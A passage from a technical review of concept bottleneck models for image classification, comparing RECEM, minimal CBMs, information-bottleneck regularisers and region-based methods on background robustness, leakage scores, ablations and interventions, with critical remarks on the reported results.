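To test whether RECEM ignores the background, Cai and colleagues trained the models on ordinary CUB photographs and tested them on birds with new backgrounds. Their three test sets are CUB_Random, CUB_Fixed/test and CUB_Black. CUB_Fixed/test is probably the original TravelingBirds test set, which Koh and colleagues distribute in a folder named CUB_fixed. The table leaves it out because every model's accuracy on it was within 0.4 points of its accuracy on CUB_Random. The drops are calculated from the reported accuracies.

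| Model | Original CUB | Random backgrounds | Drop | Black background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECEM | 79.8% | 64.1% | 15.7 | 65.0% |
| CEM | 79.0% | 60.2% | 18.8 | 62.1% |
| Coop-CBM | 79.1% | 59.5% | 19.6 | 61.3% |
| ProbCBM | 76.3% | 60.2% | 16.0 | 61.1% |
| Fuzzy CBM | 74.2% | 59.0% | 15.2 | 59.1% |
| Boolean CBM | 72.5% | 56.2% | 16.3 | 56.1% |

A Fuzzy CBM passes concept probabilities to the classifier, while a Boolean CBM passes yes-or-no values. ProbCBM adds an estimate of uncertainty to each concept. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou trained Coop-CBM with their orthogonality loss.

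RECEM was the most accurate on every set. It beat the CEM by 0.8 points on the original photographs and by 3.9 points on random backgrounds, so its accuracy dropped 3.1 points less than the CEM's. The confidence intervals overlap for black backgrounds but not for random ones.

The Fuzzy CBM, which has no nuisance code and no Mixup, lost 15.2 points, slightly less than RECEM. It had less accuracy to lose, but the two models are also close in relative terms. RECEM kept 80% of its original accuracy, the Fuzzy CBM 79% and the CEM 76%. RECEM therefore appears to keep the accuracy a CEM gains from using vectors while being about as robust as a model with one number per concept.

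RECEM lost 14.8 points with a black background, which contains no scene that could mislead a model, and 15.7 with random scenes. So most of its drop does not depend on what the new background shows. The loss could come from the missing original scene, the edges left by cutting out the bird, or the unfamiliar black surround. A test on birds pasted onto familiar scenes would help separate these causes, but neither this experiment nor the original TravelingBirds experiment included one.

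This test is also milder than the original TravelingBirds experiment, in which each species had one type of scene throughout training. RECEM was trained on ordinary CUB photographs, where birds of one species appear in varied surroundings. It has not been trained on data in which the background is almost enough to identify the species, where its adversary should do the most harm.

### Similarity before and after the change

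In their background-swap test, Cai and colleagues also examined the embeddings directly, measuring the cosine similarity between a bird's concept embeddings before and after the swap. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so a model that ignored the background completely would score 1 on every pair.

The CEM's similarities were lower and more spread out than RECEM's on all the datasets plotted. The paper graphs the distributions but doesn't give averages. Pairs of heatmaps for a few birds are consistent with this, since RECEM's attention falls on the bird, while the attention of the version without disentanglement falls partly on the scenery.

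This is the most direct evidence that RECEM's embeddings depend less on the background, because it compares the same bird with itself. But cosine similarity can also rise without any loss of background information. Return to the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose second number records the scene. Their similarity is 0. If training triples the first number in both, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a similarity of

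(3 × 3 − 1 × 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8

The second number still records the scene as clearly as before, and a classifier can read it just as easily.

Mixup makes this a real possibility, because it favours a large component that all embeddings of a concept share. Cai and colleagues also measured similarity between different birds with the same concept, for one concept and then for six more chosen at random, and describe the CEM's embeddings as inconsistent there too. If RECEM raises both similarities, part of the increase across backgrounds may reflect embeddings that have become more alike in general. Dividing the change caused by a new background by the typical difference between two birds would correct for this. Another option is to train a classifier to predict the background from the embeddings.

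Nobody has reported the matching test on the nuisance code z. If the separation works, z should change a great deal when the background changes and very little when only the wing colour changes.

### Two leakage scores that disagree

Cai and colleagues report two further measures. The Concept Alignment Score (CAS) is high when nearby embeddings have the same concept label. The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) is high when a concept's representation predicts other concepts better than it should.

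| Dataset | Score | CEM | RECEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CAS (higher is better) | 86.1 | 93.2 |
| CelebA | CAS | 79.5 | 84.4 |
| AwA2 | CAS | 94.9 | 95.7 |
| CUB | OIS (lower is better) | 43.5 | 56.5 |
| CelebA | OIS | 41.0 | 28.0 |

CAS improved on all three datasets, as expected from a method that makes embeddings with the same active concept more alike. OIS improved on CelebA, although with wide intervals (±8.2 for RECEM and ±4.2 for the CEM). OIS got much worse on CUB, which means RECEM's embedding of one concept reveals more about the others.

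Cai and colleagues attribute the bad score to correlated concepts. They argue that OIS assumes concepts are independent, and so penalises a model for faithfully representing correlated pairs, such as black backs and black underparts, which often occur together in birds. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the CEM learned from the same correlated concepts and scored 13 points better.

The adversary is another possible cause. It pushes species information into the concept embeddings, and on CUB the species determines every concept label because of the majority vote. An embedding of "black wing" that also encodes "crow" would therefore predict all the other attributes. But by the same reasoning, the score should have worsened on CelebA, where the class also determines all six concepts, and it improved. The cause remains unclear, and the paper doesn't report OIS for the ablations that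 might identify it.

### Corrections by a user

Cai and colleagues tested interventions on CUB and on two versions of CelebA. As they corrected more concepts, RECEM's accuracy rose faster than that of the other models and came close to 100% on CUB and the complete CelebA task. They take this as a sign that irrelevant information had been interfering with corrections in the other models.

The result on the incomplete CelebA task can also be read less favourably. The classes depend on eight attributes, and only six of them are concepts. If two models predict all six correctly, one can classify better only by having more information about the other two. RECEM still performed better on this task, so its embeddings may contain more information about attributes that none of its concepts name. This information improves accuracy, but it is leakage under the label-only definition. The adversary would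 encourage it, since the missing attributes help to predict the class.

None of these tests used photographs with changed backgrounds, although users would most need to correct the model on such photographs. De Santis and colleagues simulated inputs unlike the training data by adding random noise, and found that CEMs respond poorly to interventions on them. They attribute this to information from the input that remains after a correction. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) addresses the same problem with another model, MixCEM, and reports that interventions improve it more than they improve earlier models, on both familiar and shifted inputs. RECEM might respond better than a CEM to interventions on shifted inputs because its embeddings vary less with the background, but they still depend on the input, as a CEM's do.

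### Which part produces the gains

Cai and colleagues trained versions of RECEM without one or two of the three added losses. Together with the full RECEM and the CEM, which has none of these losses, they cover all eight combinations. The table gives class accuracy in per cent, with three decimals because one difference is very small.

| Added losses | CUB | CelebA | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CEM) | 79.029 | 41.719 | 90.745 |
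| Mixup | 79.498 | 46.746 | 90.552 |
| Separation | 78.893 | 43.517 | 90.003 |
| Reconstruction | 79.162 | 45.292 | 89.902 |
| Separation and reconstruction | 79.165 | 45.295 | 90.712 |
| Mixup and reconstruction | 79.572 | 46.783 | 90.622 |
| Mixup and separation | 79.463 | 46.917 | 90.540 |
| All three (RECEM) | 79.831 | 50.143 | 91.363 |

Mixup alone gives more than half of the total gain on CUB and about 60% of it on CelebA. The nuisance code with both its losses, but without Mixup, adds 0.14 points on CUB and 3.6 on CelebA. On AwA2, neither Mixup nor the nuisance code with its losses improves on the CEM by itself, but together they add 0.6 points. The CUB figures are all within a point of one another and have intervals of about ±0.4 to ±0.5, so their order means little.

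Without Mixup, the separation loss has surprisingly little effect. Adding it to a model that already has reconstruction changes accuracy by 0.003 points on both CUB and CelebA, and by 0.8 points on AwA2. The two small differences are implausible for separate training runs, since averages over five seeds normally vary by several tenths of a point. The confidence intervals are also identical, at ±0.467 on CUB and ±0.822 on CelebA, and concept accuracy on both datasets agrees to within 0.003 points. Either the loss had almost no effect on these runs, or the results for the two models share an error. The paper does not comment on the match.

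Reconstruction alone raises CelebA accuracy by 3.6 points, but separation is unlikely to explain this gain. Without the separation loss, the nuisance code can copy all of h, and the decoder can then work without the concept embeddings. This version also has no loss that favours putting the background in one code over the other. The gain may instead come from the reconstruction loss making h easier to learn from.

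On CelebA, the three losses together do much better than any two. Adding either separation or reconstruction to Mixup has almost no effect, while adding both raises accuracy by another 3.4 points. This is the best evidence in the ablations that the full nuisance code helps. But the gain was measured on faces like those in training, and accuracy can rise even when the embeddings contain more irrelevant information.

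The ablations also do not isolate the effects of the adversary and HSIC, because removing the separation loss removes both. Cai and colleagues found that validation accuracy first rises and then falls slightly as β grows, but β controls the strength of both Mixup and HSIC, so this result cannot be attributed to either one alone.

Cai and colleagues tried several values for each of the three main weights. The chosen values gave the best class accuracy on all three datasets, and larger ones usually lowered it. Raising the separation weight from 0.05 to 0.5 cut accuracy on CUB from 79.8% to 78.5%, below the CEM's accuracy. They suggest that a large weight distorts features the classifier needs. That would happen if the adversary's reversed gradients pass through the encoder into the shared image network, and they don't mention blocking those gradients.

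The biggest gap is the lack of an ablation on the background test. The 3.9-point advantage on random backgrounds could come from the nuisance code, Mixup or both. Mixup is a plausible source because species from different habitats share CUB concepts, so averaging over those birds also averages over their backgrounds. Running the Mixup-only version on the same test birds would show whether this kind of robustness requires a nuisance code.

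### Adding the losses to ordinary CBMs

Cai and colleagues also tried the same mechanisms on ordinary CBMs. These models represent each concept by one number, which leaves little to separate or average. Fixed concept values also block the gradients that the new losses rely on. Cai and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed values with representations from a concept embedding space. They acknowledge that this gives up some of a CBM's interpretability.

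| Model | CUB | CelebA | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean CBM | 73.5% | 34.0% | 89.9% |
| Boolean CBM with the mechanisms | 73.9% | 34.0% | 89.9% |
| Fuzzy CBM | 74.2% | 33.8% | 90.1% |
| Fuzzy CBM with the mechanisms | 77.9% | 44.3% | 90.7% |

The Boolean CBM barely changed. Its small gain on CUB is uncertain because the unmodified model scores 72.5% in the paper's main comparison, one percentage point lower than here, with the same confidence interval.

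The Fuzzy CBM's accuracy rose by 3.7 points on CUB and 10.5 on CelebA. But switching from numbers to embeddings would probably have raised it anyway, since the plain CEM beats the plain Fuzzy CBM by 4.8 points on CUB and 8.0 on CelebA. The trial did not include a version with the new representations but without the new losses, so we can't tell how much the mechanisms themselves add to a CBM.

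## Compressing each concept instead of adding a nuisance code

RECEM encodes the background separately, but none of its losses limits the information in the concept embeddings. The minimal concept bottleneck model (minimal CBM) of Almudévar and colleagues limits it directly, by penalising any information in a concept's code that the concept's label does not explain. It drops the nuisance code, the decoder and the adversary.

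### The information bottleneck

The penalty comes from the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000. They looked for a code Z that keeps what an input X reveals about a target Y and discards the rest, by minimising

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

The first term penalizes every bit of information the code holds about the input. The second rewards bits that help predict the target, and β sets their relative weight.

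A minimal CBM has one such bottleneck per concept, with the concept's label as the target. Let Zⱼ be the code for concept j and Cⱼ its true label. Because the network computes Zⱼ from the photograph alone, the information in the code splits into two parts:

I(Zⱼ; X) = I(Zⱼ; Cⱼ) + I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ)

The ordinary concept loss increases the first part, which makes the code sufficient. The minimal CBM adds a weighted loss on the second part for each concept. When that part is zero, the code is minimal and meets the label-only definition.

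### From mutual information to a squared distance

As in a variational autoencoder, the network outputs a centre for each code and adds Gaussian noise to it. The second part of the information is then an average of KL divergences:

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = E[KL(p(zⱼ | x) ‖ p(zⱼ | cⱼ))]

Here p(zⱼ | x) is the distribution of codes for one photograph, and p(zⱼ | cⱼ) is the distribution of codes across all photographs with the same label. The average is zero when every photograph of a black-winged bird has the same distribution of codes.

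Computing p(zⱼ | cⱼ) would mean going through the whole dataset at every training step, so the minimal CBM uses a simple distribution q(zⱼ | cⱼ) in its place. The substitution has a known effect:

E[KL(p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ))] = I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) + E[KL(p(zⱼ | cⱼ) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ))]

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on the unwanted information. If training brings this bound to zero, the unwanted information is zero too.

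Now let p(zⱼ | x) be a bell curve with centre fⱼ(x) and variance σ², and let q be a bell curve with the same variance around a fixed point μ, one for each value of the concept. The divergence between them reduces to a squared distance:

(fⱼ(x) − μ)² / 2σ²

Almudévar and colleagues use a fixed point of 3 for "black wing" and a variance of 1. If the network encodes a crow on a beach as 4.2 and a crow in a forest as 2.1, the penalty is (4.2 − 3)²/2 = 0.72 for the beach image and (2.1 − 3)²/2 ≈ 0.41 for the forest image. Both penalties are zero only when both codes equal 3, at which point the code no longer depends on the scene.

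If the two scenes are equally common, the bound on the leak averages 0.56 nats, or 0.81 bits. Someone who saw one noisy code could learn only about 0.52 bits of information about the scene, so the bound overstates the leak.

The noise is essential because without it, a network could encode the beach as 3.01 and the forest as 2.99. The penalty would be almost nothing, yet a classifier could tell the two scenes apart every time. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 hides a difference that small, unless the classifier receives the noiseless centres.

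### What the penalty removes

In the two-bit example, the bad solution put the background in the concept code and left the nuisance code constant. This penalty rules that solution out, because someone who already knows the label could still learn one bit about the photograph from the concept code. The penalty requires no background labels. It is the same for water that predicts gulls as for a branch that predicts nothing, whereas RECEM's adversary pushes information about the water towards the concept code. Encoding the water still lowers the label loss, so the outcome depends on the weight of the penalty.

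The penalty also removes detail within a concept. A pale yellow belly and a bright one both have the label "yellow belly", so it draws both towards 3.

Doubt is harder to remove. The network sees a photograph and not its label, and when a trunk hides half the wing it can only estimate a probability p that the label is "black wing". Suppose the fixed point for an absent concept is −3. The expected penalty is then lowest at

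3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3

which is 2.4 for p = 0.9 and 0 for p = 0.5. So the best code is just a rescaled probability, and it varies with anything that affects the network's confidence, such as blur or pose. The noise hides some of this variation. But the penalty can reach zero with a useful code only if the photograph settles the label, since a photograph that could have either label would need to match both fixed points at once.

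### How much nuisance information remains

Almudévar and colleagues measure leakage with an uncertainty reduction ratio (URR). They take the uncertainty about a nuisance that remains once the concept labels are known, and calculate what share of it the codes remove. At 0% the codes add no information about the nuisance beyond the labels, and at 100% they determine it completely. In Shapes3D, for example, scene orientation has 15 equally common values, which is about 3.9 bits of uncertainty. A CEM's embeddings remove 40.9% of that, or about 1.6 bits.

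The table gives the ratio for three datasets. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. The figures for the minimal CBM on CIFAR-10 were obtained with its strongest penalty.

| Dataset | Kind of nuisance | CBM | CEM | Minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Label-irrelevant | 20.6% | 40.9% | 0% |
| MPI3D | Label-relevant | 28.1% | 43.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label-relevant | 18.5% | – | 17.6% |

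On the two controlled datasets, the penalty has the effect expected from the derivation. Estimates of this ratio depend on how well a trained predictor can extract information from the codes, so an estimate of zero doesn't prove that the information is gone, but the difference from the other models is large.

The penalty barely helps on CIFAR-10, probably because many concepts are uncertain in natural photographs, so the codes vary with the network's confidence. In Shapes3D and MPI3D, every object is in plain view, so a network can predict the concepts almost perfectly and place each code on its fixed point. Concept models are mostly meant for natural photographs, so the CIFAR-10 result deserves more weight than the zeros for Shapes3D and MPI3D.

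### The cost in accuracy

On MPI3D, where the penalty removes label-relevant nuisances, label accuracy falls from about 100% for a CBM to 25% for the minimal CBM. On CUB, it falls by only about four points. The minimal CBM still recognises concepts such as wings and bills almost as accurately as the CBM, so most of the loss on CUB must come from removing other information that the concept codes used to carry to the classifier. This four-point loss is about the size of the gap that Koh and colleagues found between joint and independent training.

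The MPI3D result supports Almudévar and colleagues' view that such a loss of accuracy is not a defect. If the listed concepts support only 25% accuracy, a CBM that scores 100% is relying mostly on information missing from its explanation. The size of the drop is also useful as a rough indication of how much the concept list is missing.

A weaker penalty loses less accuracy. V-CEM, from De Santis and colleagues, uses the same kind of penalty. It behaves like a CEM when the penalty's weight is zero and approaches a CBM as the weight grows. At the weight they chose, 0.05, V-CEM matched the CEM's accuracy on CelebA, which was 13 points above that of a CBM with a two-layer classifier on the same frozen image features. On adding handwritten digits, V-CEM reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for the CEM.

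On CelebA, the model used some facial attributes as concepts and had to predict others. V-CEM's advantage over the CBM suggests that its embeddings still contain a good deal of information useful to the classifier beyond the named concepts, so these results don't show that compression has no drawbacks.

### The case for keeping some leakage

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that a good concept model does not have to eliminate all leakage. The paper reasons that concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need. Generating the lists automatically does not solve the problem, since models built on them still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks. When a list is incomplete, some of the information that determines the label is available only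 from the image. A model that cannot use this information will be inaccurate, and people will not adopt an inaccurate model just for its explanations.

Espinosa Zarlenga therefore defines a benign form of leakage. Suppose each concept's representation Ĉᵢ splits into a part C̄ᵢ that an intervention changes and a residual Rᵢ that it leaves alone. Leakage is benign under two conditions:

- I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Together, the residuals hold all the information about the label that the image has and the true concepts lack.
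- I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where −i means all the other concepts. The changeable part tells the classifier as much as the true concept would.

The ordinary label loss, computed after setting every concept to its true value, addresses the first condition. If interventions change only the concept part and the classifier is flexible enough, minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising I(Y; R | C). Using it in a CEM lengthened training by only about 10%.

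No loss enforces the second condition. Espinosa Zarlenga conjectures that it holds anyway, because training tends to find simple solutions, and reading a concept from the place where interventions put it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. An experiment on CUB supports this. While an ordinary network was being trained, true concept values replaced the outputs of 22 units in its second-to-last layer. Those units came to predict the concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, even though the network had no concept loss.

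The main experiment uses only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts, so the concept list is badly incomplete. The experiment compares an independently trained CBM with a hybrid CBM that has 500 unsupervised units in addition to its 22 concepts and is trained with a heavy weight on the new loss.

| Measurement | Independent CBM | Hybrid CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average concept AUC | 0.939 | 0.937 |

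The hybrid also gained more from corrections, and after several it was more accurate than the independent CBM with all its concepts corrected. The two models seem to use the concepts similarly. For a given species, an average of 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest classifier weights were the same in both models. The overlap was 4.5 for two independent CBMs trained from different random starts, and only 2.0 for a hybrid trained without the new loss.

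This is strong evidence that a leaky model can be accurate and respond well to corrections, but weaker evidence about explanations. Counting the five largest weights misses 500 small ones that may together decide the outcome. The small weights must matter a great deal in the hybrid, because it is 26 points more accurate with almost identical concept predictions. The random-concepts test of Zabounidis and colleagues would be a stricter check, since it exposed reliance on a side channel in models that had responded well to corrections.

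Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when the concept list is incomplete, no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse the prediction with the label. The concepts do not fully explain the label, but they do fully explain the prediction of a model that uses nothing else, even when that prediction is wrong.

The two positions disagree mainly about backgrounds. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can let a classifier exploit accidental correlations, but treats this as a general weakness of neural networks and leaves it outside the argument. Yet if water predicts gulls in the training set and the listed concepts do not identify them, water is part of I(Y; X | C), and the residuals must encode it to meet the first condition. A leak can therefore meet the definition of "benign" and still cause errors on gulls photographed away from water.

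### Corrections and an extra code

A CBM that uses raw scores has no natural value for "true", but a minimal CBM can use the fixed point towards which training has drawn every code for "true". Almudévar and colleagues argue that this makes interventions principled. If the compression has worked, correcting a concept by moving its code from −3 to 3 changes that concept and nothing else.

Correcting concepts can improve a minimal CBM only as much as its concept list allows. A CEM can improve further because its embeddings still carry information from the image after a correction. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) studies IntCEM, a CEM trained to make good use of interventions. Its embeddings leaked more than a plain CEM's on all but one task, and the paper suggests that this extra leakage may partly explain why IntCEM responds so well to interventions.

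Almudévar and colleagues propose an extra code, zₘ₊₁, for label-relevant nuisances. Adding it to a minimal CBM would produce a model much like Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid, whose 500 unsupervised units serve the same purpose. The proposal also guarantees, at least in principle, that the concept codes contain only concept-relevant information. However, compressing the concepts does not constrain zₘ₊₁, which could still duplicate them, so the model would probably need a dependence penalty or the hybrid's loss on corrected concepts.

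*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* proposes a different compromise, MixCEM. Each concept has a pair of global embeddings that are the same for every photograph, plus residual embeddings computed from the photograph. When a photograph resembles the training data, an intervention can keep the residual and benefit from the leaked information. Otherwise, the intervention reduces to a constant change, as in a minimal CBM. The scheme depends on recognising unfamiliar photographs, so a familiar gull on an unfamiliar background is an awkward case.

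### A penalty on the whole concept layer

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, also apply the information bottleneck to concepts, but with nearly opposite consequences for accuracy. Let Z be the network's internal features and Ĉ the full set of predicted concepts. They maximise

I(Z; Ĉ) + I(Ĉ; Y) − β I(X; Ĉ)

The penalty covers all the information that the concept layer holds about the photograph, including the concepts themselves, while the middle term rewards information about the class. With β = 0.5, the value they use, one bit about the water that is also one bit about the species adds half a bit to the penalty and a full bit to the reward, so the model gains by keeping it. Only information that does not help predict the class is penalized without any offsetting reward.

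| | Minimal CBM | Concepts' information bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised information | I(Zⱼ; X \| Cⱼ), for each concept | I(X; Ĉ), for the whole layer |
| Background that predicts the class | Penalised in full | Worth keeping when β is below 1 |
| One concept's code repeating another concept | Penalised, beyond what the label implies | Little or no extra penalty |
| CUB class accuracy, against an ordinary CBM | 77.6% to 73.5% | 70.8% to 72.6% |

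The two CUB baselines come from different training setups, so only the direction of change is comparable. That direction is expected, because one objective removes information about the class and the other encourages it.

Galliamov and colleagues built two versions. One estimates I(X; Ĉ) directly, by comparing how likely a photograph's noisy concept scores are given that photograph with how likely they are given a random sample of others. The second replaces the mutual information with a bound. In that bound, the penalty reduces to a factor of 1 − β on the concept term, and no separate term penalizes irrelevant information. As implemented, the second version also rewards the entropy of the concept scores, which widens their noise. It trained badly until they stopped that reward from updating the image network, a change that raised class accuracy on CUB from 60.8% to 72.6%.

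They applied both versions to six families of concept model. Accuracy rose for nearly all of them on CUB and hardly changed on AwA2. The largest gain was on aPY, a dataset of 32 everyday classes. There, the direct estimate raised the accuracy of a jointly trained CBM from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of a network without concepts. The Oracle Impurity Score fell from 4.7 to 2.0 for the joint CBM on CUB and from 8.7 to 6.1 for IntCEM.

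Regularisation also improved interventions. The ordinary joint CBM's accuracy dipped partway through a series of corrections, while the regularised versions' accuracy rose steadily. On CUB, regularisation raised the average accuracy over the whole series from 54.4% to 64.6%. Replacing 64 of the concepts with random ones removed this advantage, leaving the regularised model at 29.3% and the ordinary one at 32.1%.

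It is much less clear that compression produced these gains. The joint CBM trained with the penalty on I(X; Ĉ) had a higher I(X; Ĉ) than the one trained without it. Galliamov and colleagues explain that ordinary CBMs compress too much and discard useful features, while theirs retain what predicts the class. They may be right, but that means the model improved without the reduction the penalty was meant to cause. In IntCEM, the penalty did reduce I(X; Ĉ).

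The strength of the penalty also made almost no difference to class accuracy on CUB, which stayed between 72.2% and 72.9% for β from 0.1 to 0.9. Galliamov and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive. Every regularised model has noise added to its concept layer and extra layers to produce that noise. Either the noise or the extra layers could improve accuracy without any penalty. A run with β = 0 would show how much they contribute, but the lowest value compared was 0.1.

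Some of the leakage scores need checking too. For two of the unregularised models, every score on AwA2 matches the score on CUB to the last digit, including the standard deviations. Separate experiments on birds and mammals would not produce identical scores, so at least one set of numbers is probably in the wrong table.

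## Tying concepts to regions of the image

The penalties described so far act on codes that the network computes from the whole photograph. A wing and the branch behind it occupy different pixels, so another way to keep information about the branch out of the code for "black wing" is to restrict which parts of the image the network can use for that concept. Ordinary concept models have no such restriction, and several experiments suggest that their predictions depend on the wrong parts of the image.

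### Where concept predictions look

The first evidence came from saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an output. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues mapped single concepts in CUB photographs where the models had predicted the concept correctly. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three saliency methods. Joint and independent training gave similar results. Margeloiu and colleagues cautioned that existing saliency methods may be ill-suited to concept models. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reported that concepts with similar predicted values often have similar maps.

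Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, changed the image instead of drawing a map. They began with synthetic images of triangles and squares at fixed positions, where each shape is independent of the others and there is no shortcut to learn. For each shape, they searched for the change to the rest of the image that most altered the model's prediction for that shape. Predicted probabilities moved by at least 0.4 on average in every CBM, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer ones, although all the models were perfectly accurate. Predictions moved more in deeper models, even with the same receptive field, which is the area of the image that can affect one unit. Weight decay and adversarial training could not reduce the average movement below about 0.6 without lowering accuracy.

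Such a search can produce images unlike any photograph, so they also ran a milder test that blacks out one region at a time. The table gives the average change in a concept's predicted probability. COCO consists of everyday scenes, and its concepts are objects such as bowls.

| Dataset | Model | Own region covered | Another concept's region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes | CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
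| Synthetic shapes | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On CUB, covering an unrelated part of the bird affects a concept's prediction about as much as covering the part the concept describes. The CEM's small numbers mean that hiding a bird's tail hardly affects the prediction of its tail colour, though they may also look like robustness. The test covered only parts of the bird, so it shows that concepts draw on the rest of the bird but not whether they draw on the background.

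CUB's labels may be partly to blame. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues against dismissing CBMs before testing them on datasets that label each image separately. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* compares species-level and per-image labels for models that compute a spatial map for each concept, checking whether the map peaks near the annotated part. With species-level labels, it did so for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The models predicted body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head, which identifies the species and therefore every label. With per-image labels, the figures were 59% for heads and 46% for bodies, but still only 8% for tails and 4% for legs.

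### Grouping filters without region labels

The lightweight disentangled concept bottleneck model (LDCBM) tries to separate the parts of an image without anyone marking where they are. Huang, Lai and Yue (2025), in *Towards More Holistic Interpretability*, work with convolutional filters, small pattern detectors that slide across the image. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern appears, and LDCBM averages the map into one number per photograph. For filters i and j, it then computes

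sᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ + 1

where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between their averages across a batch. The similarity runs from 0, for filters that always move in opposite directions, to 2, for filters that always move together. Every two epochs, an algorithm called spectral clustering divides the filters into groups using these similarities. The grouping loss is

L_group = −Σₖ (similarity within group k) / (similarity between group k and the other filters)

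so training makes filters in one group respond alike and filters in different groups respond differently. A separate linear layer then predicts each concept from the filters in its assigned group, with the usual concept loss. The total is

L = L_label + λ_c L_concept + λ_g L_group

The model has as many parameters as an ordinary CBM. On CUB, it uses 16 groups for 112 concepts. These concepts describe 15 parts of the bird, so a group can at best match a body part, and several concepts have to share a group.

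Averaging discards where in the image each filter responded, which weakens the link between filters and image regions. Suppose one filter detects white wings and another detects water. If gulls in the training set nearly always appear over water, both averages are high for gulls and low for most other birds. The filters are then strongly correlated, so putting them in the same group lowers the loss. This follows from the formula, but nobody has tested it. The loss is also lowest for groups that move in opposite directions, even though such groups are as dependent as groups that move together.

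The table shows class accuracy. Huang and colleagues also added the grouping loss to a CEM.

| Model | CUB | CelebA | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 60.8% | 51.2% | 76.6% |
| LDCBM | 66.2% | 53.2% | 77.6% |
| CEM | 65.7% | 53.2% | 77.1% |
| CEM with grouping | 66.4% | 63.5% | 78.4% |

The baselines on CUB are weak, since Koh and colleagues' joint CBM reached about 80% accuracy with a larger image network. LDCBM also trained for 400 epochs and the others for 200, which Huang and colleagues say equalises the number of gradient updates. The grouping loss made the CEM respond more to its concepts, as the gap between its accuracy with all concepts correct and with all concepts wrong grew by about 20%.

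A 2026 revision adds a more relevant test, in which the experimenters mask out the background. The drops in accuracy are relative to each model's starting accuracy.

| Dataset | Model | Class accuracy, original | Class accuracy, masked | Drop in class accuracy | Drop in concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CBM | 55.5% | 22.5% | 59.5% | 4.8% |
| CUB | LDCBM | 58.0% | 31.5% | 45.7% | 5.5% |
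| CUB | CEM | 68.8% | 39.0% | 43.3% | 5.9% |
| CUB | CEM with grouping | 69.4% | 40.6% | 41.5% | 7.0% |
| CelebA | CBM | 24.0% | 14.4% | 40.0% | 3.3% |
| CelebA | LDCBM | 25.2% | 18.0% | 28.6% | 3.8% |
| CelebA | CEM | 28.4% | 13.6% | 52.1% | 3.1% |
| CelebA | CEM with grouping | 44.6% | 24.6% | 44.8% | 2.7% |

With grouping, class accuracy holds up better in all four comparisons, but concept accuracy falls further in three of them. Huang and colleagues call the concept drops comparable and take the steadier class accuracy as evidence that the concepts are based on the object. Concept accuracy is a more direct test of that claim, and the results don't support it. The starting accuracies also differ from those in the main comparison, most for LDCBM on CelebA (25.2% against 53.2%), so the two tables probably come from different test images or training runs.

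The revision includes a proof that LDCBM suppresses leakage, but the proof is for a different loss, the mutual information between a concept part and a residual part of the features. The proof also assumes that knowing a third variable never increases the information two others share. That assumption fails in the earlier toy task, where the label is true when exactly one of two concepts is true.

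### Matching patches to concepts

The disentangled optimal transport CBM (DOT-CBM), presented by Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2025) in *Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models*, deals with location directly. It uses a pretrained vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each patch and one for the whole image. A text encoder turns each concept's name into a vector. Small trainable networks called adapters then adjust the image and text vectors.

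Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving material from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. Here the sources are patches and the destinations are concepts. Patch i has a weight θᵢ to send, concept j has to receive γⱼ, and moving weight between them costs dᵢⱼ, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. The model finds the amounts qᵢⱼ that minimise

Σᵢⱼ qᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ − ε H(Q)

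where H(Q) is the entropy of the matching, which spreads it out slightly. The amounts sent to one concept form its heatmap.

DOT-CBM sets the patch weights θ using a saliency prior, which gives more weight to patches similar to the global vector. In pretrained transformers, this vector tends to represent the main object, so background patches tend to get less weight. Another prior, on the concept weights γ, gives less weight to concepts that often occur alongside others.

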